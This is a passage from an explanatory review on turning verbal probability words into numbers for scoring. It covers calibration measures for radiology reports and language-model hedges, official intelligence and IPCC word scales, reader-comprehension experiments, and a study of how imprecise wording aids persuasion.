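3. The average reading is (4 × 0.3125 + 1 × 0.375)/5 = 0.325 in the lower bin and 0.761 in the upper one.
4. The gaps are 0.225 and 0.102. Weighted by 5/16 and 11/16, they add up to an error of 0.14.

A scorer who translated "maybe" as 50% and "likely" as 75% would find an error of zero for the same writer.

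### Vagueness counted as miscalibration

The eight "maybe" claims show where the error comes from. Scored alone, they have an observed frequency of 0.5 in both bins, because half the "maybe" claims of each kind are true. The average readings are 0.3125 and 0.6875, each 0.1875 away from the observed frequency, so the error is 0.19 even though exactly half the claims are true. Using Wang and colleagues' 100 bins would not change this result.

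The two-bin version can also miss real miscalibration. For a large set of "maybe" claims, the error would still be 0.19 if anywhere from 31% to 69% of them were true, because moving the frequency towards one bin's average moves it equally far from the other's. With 100 bins, the score responds only slightly, and the error is 0.22 if 35% of the claims are true.

The reason is an assumption in Wang and colleagues' proof that their estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the right values as the number of claims grows. They assume that where a reading falls within a word's curve is independent of whether the claim is true. This treats the writer as someone who draws a random number from the "maybe" curve for each claim. A forecaster who did that would be badly calibrated, since claims given 20% and claims given 80% would come true equally often. But a writer who says "maybe" may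 mean 50% every time, or may privately give some claims 35% and others 65% and be well calibrated on both.

The score makes more sense as a measure of communication. For a single word and many narrow bins, it equals the average distance between individual readings of the word and the fraction of claims that are true. Someone who reads "maybe" as 70% is misled by 20 points if half the claims are true, whatever the writer meant. A writer can also improve the score by being clearer, as a measure of communication should allow. Replacing "maybe" with "an exactly even chance" in the eight claims cuts the error from 0.19 to zero without any change in the writer's judgment.

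To separate the two kinds of error, a scorer can calculate what the writer's error would have been if the share of true claims for each word had matched the word's mean probability. In the example, this baseline is 0.14, which equals the writer's total error. If only four of the eight "likely" claims had been true, the total error would have been 0.23, and better judgment could have removed the 0.09 above the baseline.

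### Radiologists and the swapping of phrases

Wang and colleagues applied the score to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The two scans in each pair took place within 12 hours of each other, and the researchers treated the more detailed CT report as the outcome. A language model extracted each condition and the phrase attached to it. On about 150 hand-labelled reports, its extractions were correct 97% of the time for X-rays and 91% for CT scans.

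CT reports contain hedges too, so some outcomes were themselves uncertain. Wang and colleagues counted a hedged claim as true in proportion to the share of its word's distribution at or above 50%. With Beta(3,1), a CT report of "likely pneumonia" would count as 87.5% true, even though the distribution's mean is only 75%. This method makes the outcomes seem more certain than the wording of the CT reports implies.

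The radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis (the partial collapse of a lung) and overconfident about infection. Across conditions, they tended to be underconfident when they used weak words such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". Wang and colleagues connect this pattern to earlier research on how people perceive probabilities. But the method itself produces some of the pattern. In the example above, the writer's frequencies match both words perfectly. Yet the frequency is 55% in the lower bin, where the average reading is 33%, and 66% in the upper bin, where the average reading is 76%, so the writer appears underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one.

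To give advice, Wang and colleagues calculate what would happen to the error if the writer replaced one phrase with another. The cost of changing word *k* to word *l* is

$$C_{kl} = \frac{\text{ECE}_{k\to l} - \text{ECE}}{a_k}$$

where $a_k$ is the share of claims that use word *k*. A negative cost means that the swap helps. Take the writer with four true claims among the eight marked "likely", whose error is 0.234. Changing every "likely" to "maybe" gives sixteen "maybe" claims, half of them true, and an error of 0.1875. Since half the claims used "likely", the cost is (0.1875 − 0.234)/0.5, or about −0.09.

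An optimization method called optimal transport then finds the set of swaps with the lowest total cost, including a penalty for changing the overall mix of phrases too much. The result can be a partial swap, such as changing 30% of a radiologist's uses of "likely" to "may", with those cases chosen at random. A radiologist would do better to change the cases with the weakest evidence.

For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the recommendation was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may". For atelectasis, the recommendation in the main discussion is to replace "absent" with "may", but a figure caption has "present" instead of "absent". Only the main discussion's version makes sense as a correction for underconfidence, because it raises the stated probability. The replacements lowered the calibration error and the Brier score on reports held back for testing.

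Swapping words does not help a radiologist identify which patients have the condition, so discrimination can improve only through better diagnosis. Wang and colleagues also warn against changing every "present" to "maybe", which would make the reports much less informative. They did not test whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it.

### Language models and the source of the curves

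Wang and colleagues also had language models answer science questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The models gave their confidence either as a number or by choosing from 12 phrases. For the comparison below, Wang and colleagues converted each phrase to the mean of its curve, so a phrase's vagueness doesn't add to the error.

| Model | SciQ, number | SciQ, phrase | TruthfulQA, number | TruthfulQA, phrase |
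|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Swapping phrases reduced the errors on TruthfulQA to between 0.04 and 0.10. On SciQ it helped only Gemini, whose error fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

These models date from 2024, and the phrases' apparent advantage depends on how they are translated into probabilities. GPT-4o had supplied both the phrases and the curves. Calibration errors were higher when the models used phrases and curves from a survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. GPT-4o's error, now calculated with the full curves, rose from 0.11 with its own phrases to 0.20 with the survey's on SciQ, and from 0.26 to 0.37 on TruthfulQA.

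Wang and colleagues conclude that models do better with their own phrases and the meanings they assign to them. That may be right, but narrower curves alone would also lower the error. The survey's curves are the relevant ones for readers of a model's answers, because readers do not know what probabilities GPT-4o assigns to "probably".

### Faithfulness Divergence

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also represent readings with a beta distribution, but their score treats disagreement in the opposite way. Faithfulness Divergence measures how much a belief with the shape of the readers' curve would have to change once the outcome was known. Yeh and colleagues call *a* + *b* the concentration. It is high when readers agree and low when they don't. Learning the outcome adds 1 to *a* if the claim is true and 1 to *b* if it is false, and the penalty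 is

$$\text{FD} = (a+b)\;\text{KL}\bigl(\text{Beta}(a+o,\;b+1-o)\;\|\;\text{Beta}(a,b)\bigr)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Multiplying by the concentration penalizes a mistake more when readers agreed on what the word meant.

For a false claim with mean reading *μ* and concentration *κ*, the formula becomes

$$\text{FD} = \kappa\left[\ln\frac{1}{1-\mu} + \psi(b+1) - \psi(\kappa+1)\right]$$

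where *ψ* is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Suppose the mean reading is 65.6% and the concentration is 1, so that many readings lie near 0 or near 100%. Then *b* is 0.344, and the penalty is 1.067 − 0.120 − 0.423, or about 0.52. As readers come to agree on 65.6%, the penalty approaches *μ*/(2(1 − *μ*)), which is 0.95. The penalty for a true claim also rises with agreement.

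| Mean reading 65.6% | Readers disagree widely (concentration 1) | Readers agree completely |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Claim is true | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Using this as a score rewards ambiguous wording. If 65.6% of such claims are true, the average penalty is 0.50 when readers agree and 0.29 when they disagree widely. A writer could therefore improve the score by choosing a phrase that half the audience takes to mean nearly certain and the other half takes to mean nearly impossible.

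When a claim is false, wider disagreement about the phrase, with the same mean, leaves more readers almost certain of the claim. This weakens the argument that the penalty should be lower because other readers doubted it. The argument is weaker still when the claim is true, because the penalty falls even though readers who took the phrase to mean 10% were misled.

The two scores differ sharply for "maybe". If readers agree that it means 50%, and half the claims that use it are true, Wang and colleagues' error is zero and Faithfulness Divergence is 0.50. If the readings instead follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, Wang and colleagues' error rises to 0.19 and Faithfulness Divergence falls to 0.44.

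Faithfulness Divergence also favours understatement. Suppose all readers agree on what a phrase means, and a writer thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true. The expected penalty is 0.50 if the phrase conveys 90%, but only 0.30 if it conveys 75%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is lowest when the phrase conveys 90%.

Yeh and colleagues describe their measure as a diagnostic tool to use alongside a calibration score, not as a proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest statements). To support it, they compared four groups of answers by a small Llama model. False answers with a mean reading of 81% and high agreement received an average penalty of 2.93, and those with a mean of 66% and low agreement received 0.49. Other measures, including the Brier score averaged over the readings, did not rank all four groups in the order Yeh and colleagues expected. But that order came from their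 own definition of surprise, so the comparison shows only that the formula works as designed. The two groups of false answers also differed in both mean reading and agreement.

"Faithful" has another meaning in this field. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for agreement between a model's wording and its internal confidence. A model that is 90% confident and uses words that people read as 90% is faithful in this sense even when its answer is wrong, although Faithfulness Divergence would penalize that answer heavily.

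### Rewriting answers to fit a target curve

Yeh and colleagues also built a method for changing a language model's hedges:

1. Estimate the confidence behind an answer. The best signal came from asking the model the same question 20 times and counting how many answers shared the most common meaning.
2. Correct the mean of that estimate with a curve fitted to questions whose answers are known. The concentration stays the same, because no outcome can show how much readers ought to disagree.
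3. Search a list of hedging phrases, each with its own beta distribution, for the five closest to the corrected estimate.
4. Give those phrases to a language model and have it rewrite the answer.

They tested the method on five models and three question sets. With the best signal, Faithfulness Divergence fell by an average of 22% to 66%, depending on the question set, and Wang and colleagues' calibration error fell by 45% to 59%. Telling a model to hedge when uncertain had a much smaller effect. On TruthfulQA, that instruction reduced GPT-OSS-20B's calibration error from 0.392 to 0.375, while rewriting reduced it to 0.179.

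The rewritten answers still separated right from wrong rather poorly, averaging between 0.59 and 0.66 on the ranking measure, where guessing scores 0.5. Weaker signals sometimes made results worse. When the method relied on the confidence readers inferred from GPT-OSS-20B's original wording, Faithfulness Divergence nearly doubled on one set of questions.

The readers were three small language models, which each rated every answer three times. Their ratings correlated at 0.85 with human ones on a separate benchmark, but their instructions included human ratings of common phrases. The instructions also required scores near 100 for short, unhedged answers, which predetermined much of the original answers' apparent overconfidence. The same three models had rated the phrases in the list, so the rewriting may suit them better than it suits people. Their disagreement may also be a poor substitute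 for disagreement among human readers, because the models in Belem and colleagues' study kept closely to the most common human answer.

### Fitting the numbers to a model's own record

A scorer can also estimate each phrase's value from outcomes instead of from readers' interpretations. Duan and colleagues did this for language models and compared the results with a table of human interpretations of 115 phrases, which they compiled from four earlier publications. The table has an average of 336 ratings per phrase.

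The publications reported their results in different forms, so Duan and colleagues had to convert them. They used reported averages directly and replaced ranges with their midpoints, so "likely" at 55% to 85% became 70%. They also rescaled a seven-point confidence scale to run from 0 to 1, which assumes that the middle of the scale means 50%. In the merged table, "don't know" is at 43%, and "quite probable" (60%) is below "probable" (68%). Duan and colleagues call all these phrases uncertainty markers, and many of them, such as "I think", are broader than probability words.

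Duan and colleagues score an answer by averaging the values of its confidence phrases. In one example, a DeepSeek model gave a wrong medical diagnosis using "fairly confident" (76%) and "most likely" (85%), so the answer received a confidence score of about 81%. But the exam question asked for the "most likely" cause, so the model may have copied that phrase rather than used it to express confidence.

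For the fitted table, Duan and colleagues took 300 questions from each dataset and chose the values that best predicted which answers were right. If $c$ is the average fitted value of the phrases in an answer, and $o$ is 1 when the answer is right, the method minimizes the average of

$$-\,o\ln c - (1-o)\ln(1-c)$$

If a phrase always appears alone, its best value is the share of the answers containing it that are right. A further term pulls the values of similarly worded phrases closer together, which makes the values of rare phrases more stable.

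| Phrase | Human readings | GPT-4o, science | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-3.5, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% | 88% | not listed |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% | not listed | not listed |
| Likely | 66% | 0% | not listed | 99.7% |
| I think | 63% | 71% | 72% | 91% |
| Not completely confident | 60%, with "but I think it's" | not listed | 76% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues describe the gap between the first two columns as a difference in how people and models express uncertainty. Their title suggests that models use "very likely" to mean "uncertain". The fitted values can't show that because of the identification problem. A model that used "very likely" for 85% and was overconfident could have the same outcomes. When Petridis and colleagues asked models directly what probability words meant, most of the answers were close to human averages, which makes overconfidence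 the more plausible explanation.

Many of the values are also too erratic to show what the phrases mean. GPT-3.5's "not completely confident" has a value of 76% for science questions and almost zero for medical ones. Eight of GPT-4o's phrases, including "very likely", "because" and "closely tied", have the same value, 0.355. All of GPT-4o's values are multiples of 1/31, and Duan and colleagues do not explain why. A small sample would make such values unstable. If a phrase appears in ten answers and seven are right, the standard error of the 70% is about 14 points.

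The fitted table predicts errors better than the human table. Duan and colleagues tested it on up to 1,000 other questions from each dataset. With the human table, GPT-4o scored 0.41 on the ranking measure for school mathematics, meaning its stronger phrases accompanied wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The fitted values raised this to about 0.6, and on science questions GPT-4o reached 0.70. Values learned from one model also worked fairly well on others, with scores from 0.60 to 0.72.

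A scorer can use a fitted table to find out whether a model's phrases carry information, and to tell regular users what to expect when the model uses those phrases on similar questions. The table does not show how new readers will understand the phrases. It also does not show whether the model was calibrated, because the table's values were fitted to the outcomes.

### Comparing the four translations

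The writer who marked 20 claims "likely" and was right about 13 of them gets a different result from each kind of translation.

| Translation | Data it needs | Question it answers | Result for 13 true out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | A survey average, or the writer's own definition | Does the frequency match the usual or intended meaning? | Overconfident by 7 points if "likely" means 72% |
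| Range | The lowest and highest plausible readings | Is the frequency outside every plausible meaning? | No fault found for 60% to 85% |
| Distribution | Many individual readings of the word | How far are individual readings from the frequency? | Error of 0.19 with Beta(3,1) and 100 bins, compared with 0.16 if 15 had been true |
| Fitted value | Outcomes of many claims by the same writer | How often is this writer right when using the word? | 65%, with no calibration error by construction |

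With only 20 claims, the range is the safest basis for criticizing the writer, because one or two different outcomes would noticeably shift the other results. With several hundred claims, a scorer can compare the fitted value with the survey's distribution to see how many new readers the word would mislead, and by how much.

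## Word scales and numbers in reports written by people

An organization can define its probability words in advance by publishing a word scale, an official list that gives a range of numbers for each permitted word. A scorer who finds "likely" in one of its reports can then look up the range instead of choosing one. Kent's office never adopted his table, but intelligence organizations in the US and the UK introduced scales in the mid-2000s. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) attributes their introduction partly to the misleading intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that preceded the invasion of Iraq.

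### Four official scales

The US scale is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets rules for all US intelligence agencies. The UK scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces the scale from NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) lists the terms that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses in its reports on climate research.

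| US | UK | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1% to 5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | | Exceptionally unlikely: below 1% |
| Very unlikely: 5% to 20% | Highly unlikely: about 10% to 20% | Highly unlikely: below 10% | Very unlikely: below 10% |
| Unlikely: 20% to 45% | Unlikely: about 25% to 35% | Unlikely: 10% to 40% | Unlikely: below 33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45% to 55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | Even chance: 40% to 60% | More likely than not: above 50% |
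| Likely: 55% to 80% | Likely or probable: about 55% to 75% | Likely: 60% to 90% | Likely: above 66% |
| Very likely: 80% to 95% | Highly likely: about 80% to 90% | Highly likely: above 90% | Very likely: above 90% |
| Almost certain: 95% to 99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | | Virtually certain: above 99% |

Organizations use different words for the same probability. A writer who thinks an event is 85% probable should call it "very likely" in a US report, "highly likely" in a UK one, and "likely" in a NATO or IPCC one. If the probability is 57%, the correct term is "likely" in a US or UK report but "even chance" in a NATO one.

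A scorer's verdict also depends on the scale. If 13 of a writer's 20 "likely" claims prove true, the frequency is 65%, which is within the US, UK and NATO ranges for "likely" but just below the IPCC's. With 14 true claims, it would be 70%, which is within all four.

The UK yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges, and an analyst can usually round to the nearest range. But it has no term for exactly 50%, so an analyst who thinks the chances are even must choose a term for a higher or lower probability. Dhami criticized an earlier British scale for the same reason. The yardstick also uses "realistic possibility" for probabilities from 40% to just under 50%. Mandel and Irwin cite this as an example of a scale making an especially vague expression official. A reader who thinks "possible" gives no odds will not guess that "realistic possibility" refers to that range.

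The IPCC's ranges overlap. An event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", because "likely" covers 66% to 100%. Wintle and colleagues point out that a reader could easily assume that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

The US and UK scales have rules that separate the probability of a claim from confidence in the analysis. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, so they can't write "We have high confidence that an attack is likely". The UK government has analysts rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low, based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. Analysts must also avoid sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because "might" implies a judgment without making it clear.

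### Whether writers use the words as defined

A scorer who applies the official range assumes that the writer had that range in mind. Dhami describes two studies that cast doubt on this. In the first, 119 CIA analysts listed the phrases they used for probabilities. Each listed about eight, and together they listed 170 different phrases. Only about 70 analysts included "likely" or "unlikely". In the second, 61 Canadian and British analysts judged how well various percentages matched the terms on the US and UK scales of the time. They put the terms in roughly the official order, but the numbers they gave them were different from the official ones.

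One practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the US framework. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the research.

If a US analyst habitually uses "unlikely" to mean 15%, and 15% of those events happen, the analyst's probabilities are well calibrated. Scoring the reports against the official scale will still show an error, because "unlikely" starts at 20% on that scale. The analyst's only mistake is using the wrong word for 15%.

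### Whether readers apply the ranges

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how readers interpreted sentences from IPCC reports. One group had no guidance, another could consult the IPCC's table, and a third saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". This third, combined format produced the best agreement with the IPCC's scale. Later studies, including one with samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages, also found that the combined format worked better.

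Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US scale. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. One group saw only the words, and another could click on a link to the full scale. A third could see a word's range by moving the mouse over it, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word.

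The table shows how often readers' answers agreed with the official ranges in these experiments and in one by Mandel and Irwin. The figures for Budescu and colleagues come from Wintle and colleagues.

| Experiment | Words alone | Separate table | Pop-up range | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, IPCC scale, three formats | 21% | 19% | | 30% |
| Budescu and colleagues, IPCC scale, two formats | | 27% | | 40% |
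| Wintle and colleagues, US scale | 59% | 64% | 65% | 82% |
| Mandel and Irwin, NATO scale | | 40% | | 69% |

Agreement was much lower for the IPCC scale partly because its ranges are further from ordinary usage. In the health studies, the average reading of "very likely" was 84%, which is within the US scale's range but below the IPCC's. In one experiment by Budescu and colleagues, readers' best estimates averaged 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", although the official ranges are below 33% and above 66%. Readers' views on climate change also affected their answers.

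An organization could therefore improve agreement by choosing ranges that match what readers already think the words mean. The UK government says its yardstick does this as far as possible, but its range for "unlikely", 25% to 35%, may be too high. When Wintle and colleagues asked people what the word meant without any context, the average answer was 22%, and in the health studies it was 18%.

Wintle and colleagues also measured how much each reader's whole range overlapped with the official one, dividing the part the two ranges shared by their total span. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, and the official range is 5% to 20%, the ranges share 10 percentage points out of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the linked table, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with brackets.

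This measure penalizes readers for being precise. Someone who takes NATO's "even chance" to mean 45% to 55% scores only 50%, even though that whole range is within NATO's 40% to 60%. Mandel and Irwin preferred to measure how much of the reader's range lies inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%. When they reanalysed Wintle and colleagues' data that way, agreement rose in every format, but brackets still had an advantage.

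About 18% of best estimates in Wintle and colleagues' bracket group, and 31% in Mandel and Irwin's, fell outside the stated range, even though it was printed in brackets in the sentence. Carelessness explains some of this, since about 19% of Mandel and Irwin's participants gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest values. Other participants may have reported what they believed rather than what the analyst meant.

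### Why a separate table helps so little

Most readers don't look at the table. In one of Budescu and colleagues' surveys, participants opened it only one time in eight. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, 47% of those with a link to the table clicked on it at least once, and they did so for only two of the eight sentences on average. Even among people who had opened the table, the average overlap was 44%, compared with 66% for numbers in brackets.

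Mandel and Irwin showed everyone the NATO scale first, so that readers didn't have to look it up themselves. Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the US, then read a fictional intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians in danger. It said that half of them were "likely" or "unlikely" to survive, or to die. Participants saw the word alone, its range alone, or both, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

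When people saw only the word, their median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although about half of them had just seen that NATO puts "likely" above 60% and "unlikely" below 40%. Those in that half who chose to look at the ranges again did better, but still worse than people who had a range in the sentence.

The other half of the word-only group saw the scale's five terms in order, without any numbers. Their best estimates were not significantly worse than those of people who had seen the ranges, but a smaller share of their own range fell inside NATO's (33% compared with 40%). Defining the words numerically on an earlier page therefore helped little.

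A probable reason is that readers have to remember the definition and set aside the word's usual meaning while thinking about the civilians. Experts have similar trouble. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, trained to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, still translated the phrases differently when the context changed. If the sentence includes a number, readers don't have to look up or remember a definition.

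The medians were nearly identical partly because some people answered 50%. About 37% of the word-only group answered between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw the word and range and 6% of those who saw only the range. About 11% of the word-only group gave roughly 50% as their best, lowest and highest estimate. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people cannot convert probability words into numbers at all, although they were no less numerate than the others.

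The scenario may have contributed, because the only proportion in the word-only sentence was "half of these civilians", which a confused reader could have turned into 50%. When Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%, the medians for "likely" and "unlikely" moved into the official ranges, but readers who saw numbers still agreed with the scale more often.

### Words with numbers and numbers alone

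If most of the benefit comes from the number, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin found no significant difference between a word with a numerical range and the range alone on any of their three measures.

| Measure of agreement with NATO's scale | Word alone | Word and range | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates inside the official range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Share of the reader's range inside the official range | 40% | 72% | 75% |
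| Average distance of best estimate from the middle of the range | 21 points | 14 points | 15 points |

Keeping the word beside the number can mislead readers if the word's ordinary meaning conflicts with the number. Mandel and Irwin describe a study by Knapp and colleagues (2016) in which people judged the risks of a cancer treatment. Some participants read a word with a number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the words overestimated them by far more. Readers of health information take "common" to mean 59% on average, so the word may have raised that group's estimates.

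A more serious difficulty is that readers can mistake the range printed beside a word for the analyst's own margin of uncertainty about the event. In a NATO report, "likely (60% to 90%)" only defines the word, and the range is the same whether the analyst thinks the probability is 62% or 88%. Mandel and Irwin would drop the official words and let analysts state a number or a range for each judgment. An analyst could then write "60% to 70%" about one event and "50% to 90%" about another, and readers could see from the widths how uncertain the analyst was about each estimate.

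For scoring, a single best estimate is the most useful addition. With "likely (60% to 90%)", a scorer can check only whether a long-run frequency is inside the range, but with "likely (about 70%)", they can calculate a Brier score. Mandel and Irwin cite studies in which readers interpreted the same range in different ways that suited their worldviews, and in which adding a best estimate reduced the disagreement.

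### Writers who want to persuade

The wide official ranges also let a writer mislead without saying anything false. An analyst who puts a probability at 61% can truthfully write "likely (60% to 90%)", and a reader who takes the midpoint will think it is 75%. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, tested whether people exploit this kind of imprecision.

In their first study, 500 senders told 500 receivers the chance of drawing a red ball from a box:

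1. The sender saw the proportion of red balls on a slider, without an exact figure.
2. The sender learned what would earn a bonus. In some rounds it was an accurate guess by the receiver, in others a high guess, and in others a low one.
3. The sender wrote a message with a number and another with a word, chosen from a list of 13.
4. The sender said which of the two messages to send. The researchers followed this choice half the time and otherwise picked a message at random, so the sender had a reason to take care over both.
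5. The receiver read the message and guessed the chance of red.

For half the senders, the alternative to a number was a range rather than a word. The range was always 10 points wide, such as "between 55 and 65 percent".

| What earned the sender a bonus | Chose a word over a number | Chose a range over a number |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | 14% | 22% |
| A high guess | 35% | 51% |
| A low guess | 40% | 54% |

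An incentive to persuade made people choose words over numbers more often, by 25 percentage points on average. In a second study, 145 academic researchers described the effects of policies, as reported in published papers, to government policymakers. Some of the researchers would earn more if the policymaker thought the effect was large, and this incentive raised the use of words over numbers by 29 points from a base of 13%.

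Thaler and colleagues attribute the shift to plausible deniability. If the true chance is 57% and the sender wants the receiver to guess high, reporting "66%" would be a lie, and most people dislike lying. Reporting "probable" might lead the receiver to the same guess, but the sender can tell themselves or others that 57% is probable.

The senders' messages support this account. When senders had a reason to persuade, about 26% of their numbers were more than 3 points off in the profitable direction, compared with about half of their words. The researchers measured a word's slant using the number the sender had given for it in a separate task, which paid senders for predicting the average answer.

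In 28% of cases the sender slanted the word but not the number, and in only 2% the sender slanted the number but not the word. Senders who preferred to send the word slanted it by 10.5 points more than their numbers. Those who preferred the number slanted both about equally. Senders also chose imprecise messages more often when the true chance was bad for them.

Senders could have chosen words because they felt friendlier or more natural than numbers, rather than because they were vague. The results for ranges help to rule this out. "Between 55 and 65 percent" is as numerical as "60 percent", but if the true chance is 57%, only the single figure is false. An incentive to persuade raised the choice of ranges by 30 points, about as much as it raised the choice of words, so imprecision alone seems enough to attract senders who want to persuade. A rule that requires only "numbers" would still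 allow this imprecision if it accepted wide ranges without a best estimate.

When senders wanted receivers to be accurate, receivers' guesses were off by an average of 2.5 points if the sender gave a number and 8.7 if the sender used a word. When senders wanted to persuade, the average errors rose to 12.9 and 26.1 points. Telling receivers about the sender's incentive barely helped. Their guesses would have been more accurate if they had shifted them against the sender's interest, by about 6 points after a number and 16 after a word.

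Using numbers does not make people honest. Some senders lied outright, and when senders had a reason to push the guess up, the most inflated 30% of their numbers were exaggerated by an average of 39 points. But a scorer can catch a writer who repeatedly inflates numbers, because they will not match the outcomes, while a writer who says "probable" every time can always claim to have meant a lower probability.

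In the experiment, unlike in most writing, senders could see the true proportion and knew when they were exaggerating. Someone arguing a case may sincerely overestimate its strength, and asking for numbers would then produce inflated figures. An editor can still learn from where a writer switches between numbers and words. If the writer gives percentages for strong points and "probably" for weak ones, the editor should ask for the missing numbers.

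### False precision and the cost of rounding

Officials most often object to numbers because they look more exact than the judgment behind them. The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might seem too precise. The practitioner in The Cipher Brief doubts that anyone can forecast human behaviour to within five points and asks for broader categories.

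Some readers would probably take "55%" as the result of a calculation, but this objection applies to single figures, not to all numbers. In the UK, "likely" already stands for about 55% to 75%, so an analyst who wrote that range would claim no more precision than one who wrote the word. The US scale requires five-point accuracy only near its ends, and its "unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25 points.

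Whether finer distinctions mean anything can be tested by rounding a forecaster's numbers to the steps of a word scale and comparing the Brier scores. Suppose the forecaster's numbers are well calibrated in detail, so that events given 58% happen less often than events given 76%. If a scorer replaces a stated probability *f* with the midpoint *t* of its step, the expected score gets worse by $(f-t)^2$. For probabilities spread evenly over a step of width *w*, the average loss is

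$$\frac{w^2}{12}$$

This loss is 0.0052 for the US "likely", which is 25 points wide, and 0.0075 for NATO's, which is 30 points wide. If the forecasts were spread evenly over the whole scale, the average loss would be about 0.003 for the US scale and 0.005 for NATO's. These losses are small compared with the 0.074 that Mandel and Barnes's analysts scored, but not trivial.

If the difference between 58% and 76% is only noise, rounding will not worsen the score and may improve it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on one large set of forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to the steps of common word scales made them less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions carried information.

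That result doesn't justify two-digit probabilities for every writer. Tournament forecasters practise on questions with clear outcomes and see their scores, but most people who write arguments do neither. A scorer could run the same test on one writer's record, but with an expected loss of only 0.003, it would take roughly a thousand claims to distinguish that loss from chance. Until then, a writer can reasonably round to the nearest 5 or 10 points. Rounding to the nearest 10 worsens the score by at most 0.0008 on average.

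The Brier score also understates the effect of rounding the probabilities of rare events. NATO's "highly unlikely" covers both a 9% chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance. Replacing the smaller chance with the midpoint of 5% adds only about 0.0025 to the expected score. But if the event would cost a billion dollars, the expected loss is $90 million at 9% and $100,000 at 1 in 10,000, so a government should respond to the two warnings differently.

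### Readers who struggle with numbers

Organizations also defend words by arguing that many readers are poor with numbers, but Mandel and Irwin reply that these readers have trouble with word scales too. In their experiment, people with lower scores on a ten-question numeracy test agreed less with the NATO scale, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.24 depending on the measure. Wintle and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 among participants who had access to the US scale in some form.

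This shows that readers still have to work with numbers when they use a word scale, because they must convert each word into a percentage. The two correlations don't establish that less numerate readers do better with numbers than with words, because both combine people who saw different formats. Testing that would require comparing the formats among less numerate readers alone.

Probability words without numbers may still suit a reader who only needs to know whether to worry. But they give that reader a general impression rather than the writer's estimate, and the impression depends heavily on the phrasing, as with the migraine treatment that had "some possibility" of helping or was "quite uncertain" to help. A writer could give such readers the number in another form, such as "about 7 times in 10", which a scorer can still use.

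### Writers who prefer words

People generally prefer to give probabilities in words and to receive them in numbers, and Mandel and Irwin cite several studies that found this mismatch. Even accountants tend to prefer words. Mandel and Irwin also cite a count in which 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts in US National Weather Service tweets were in words.

Writers find words easier and more natural than numbers, which helps when they are in a hurry. They may also prefer words because nobody can check them. Dhami reports that Canadian analysts were reluctant to use numbers partly because managers could use them to evaluate the analysts, which is no reason for readers to accept words instead.

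The preference can change with practice. Between 2004 and 2011, Barnes had analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers after the probability words in their reports. According to Wintle and colleagues' summary of his account, the analysts at first resisted the numbers, especially percentages, which they thought would look like scientific measurements. They then got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments of probability. Barnes had promoted the change himself and had no comparison group, so his account is better evidence that the practice is workable than that it improved the analysis.

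The preference for words also weakens when the writer already has a number and wants the reader to be accurate. In Thaler and colleagues' first study, senders in that position chose the number over words 86% of the time. But they only had to read a proportion off a slider, whereas an analyst has to work one out from conflicting reports.

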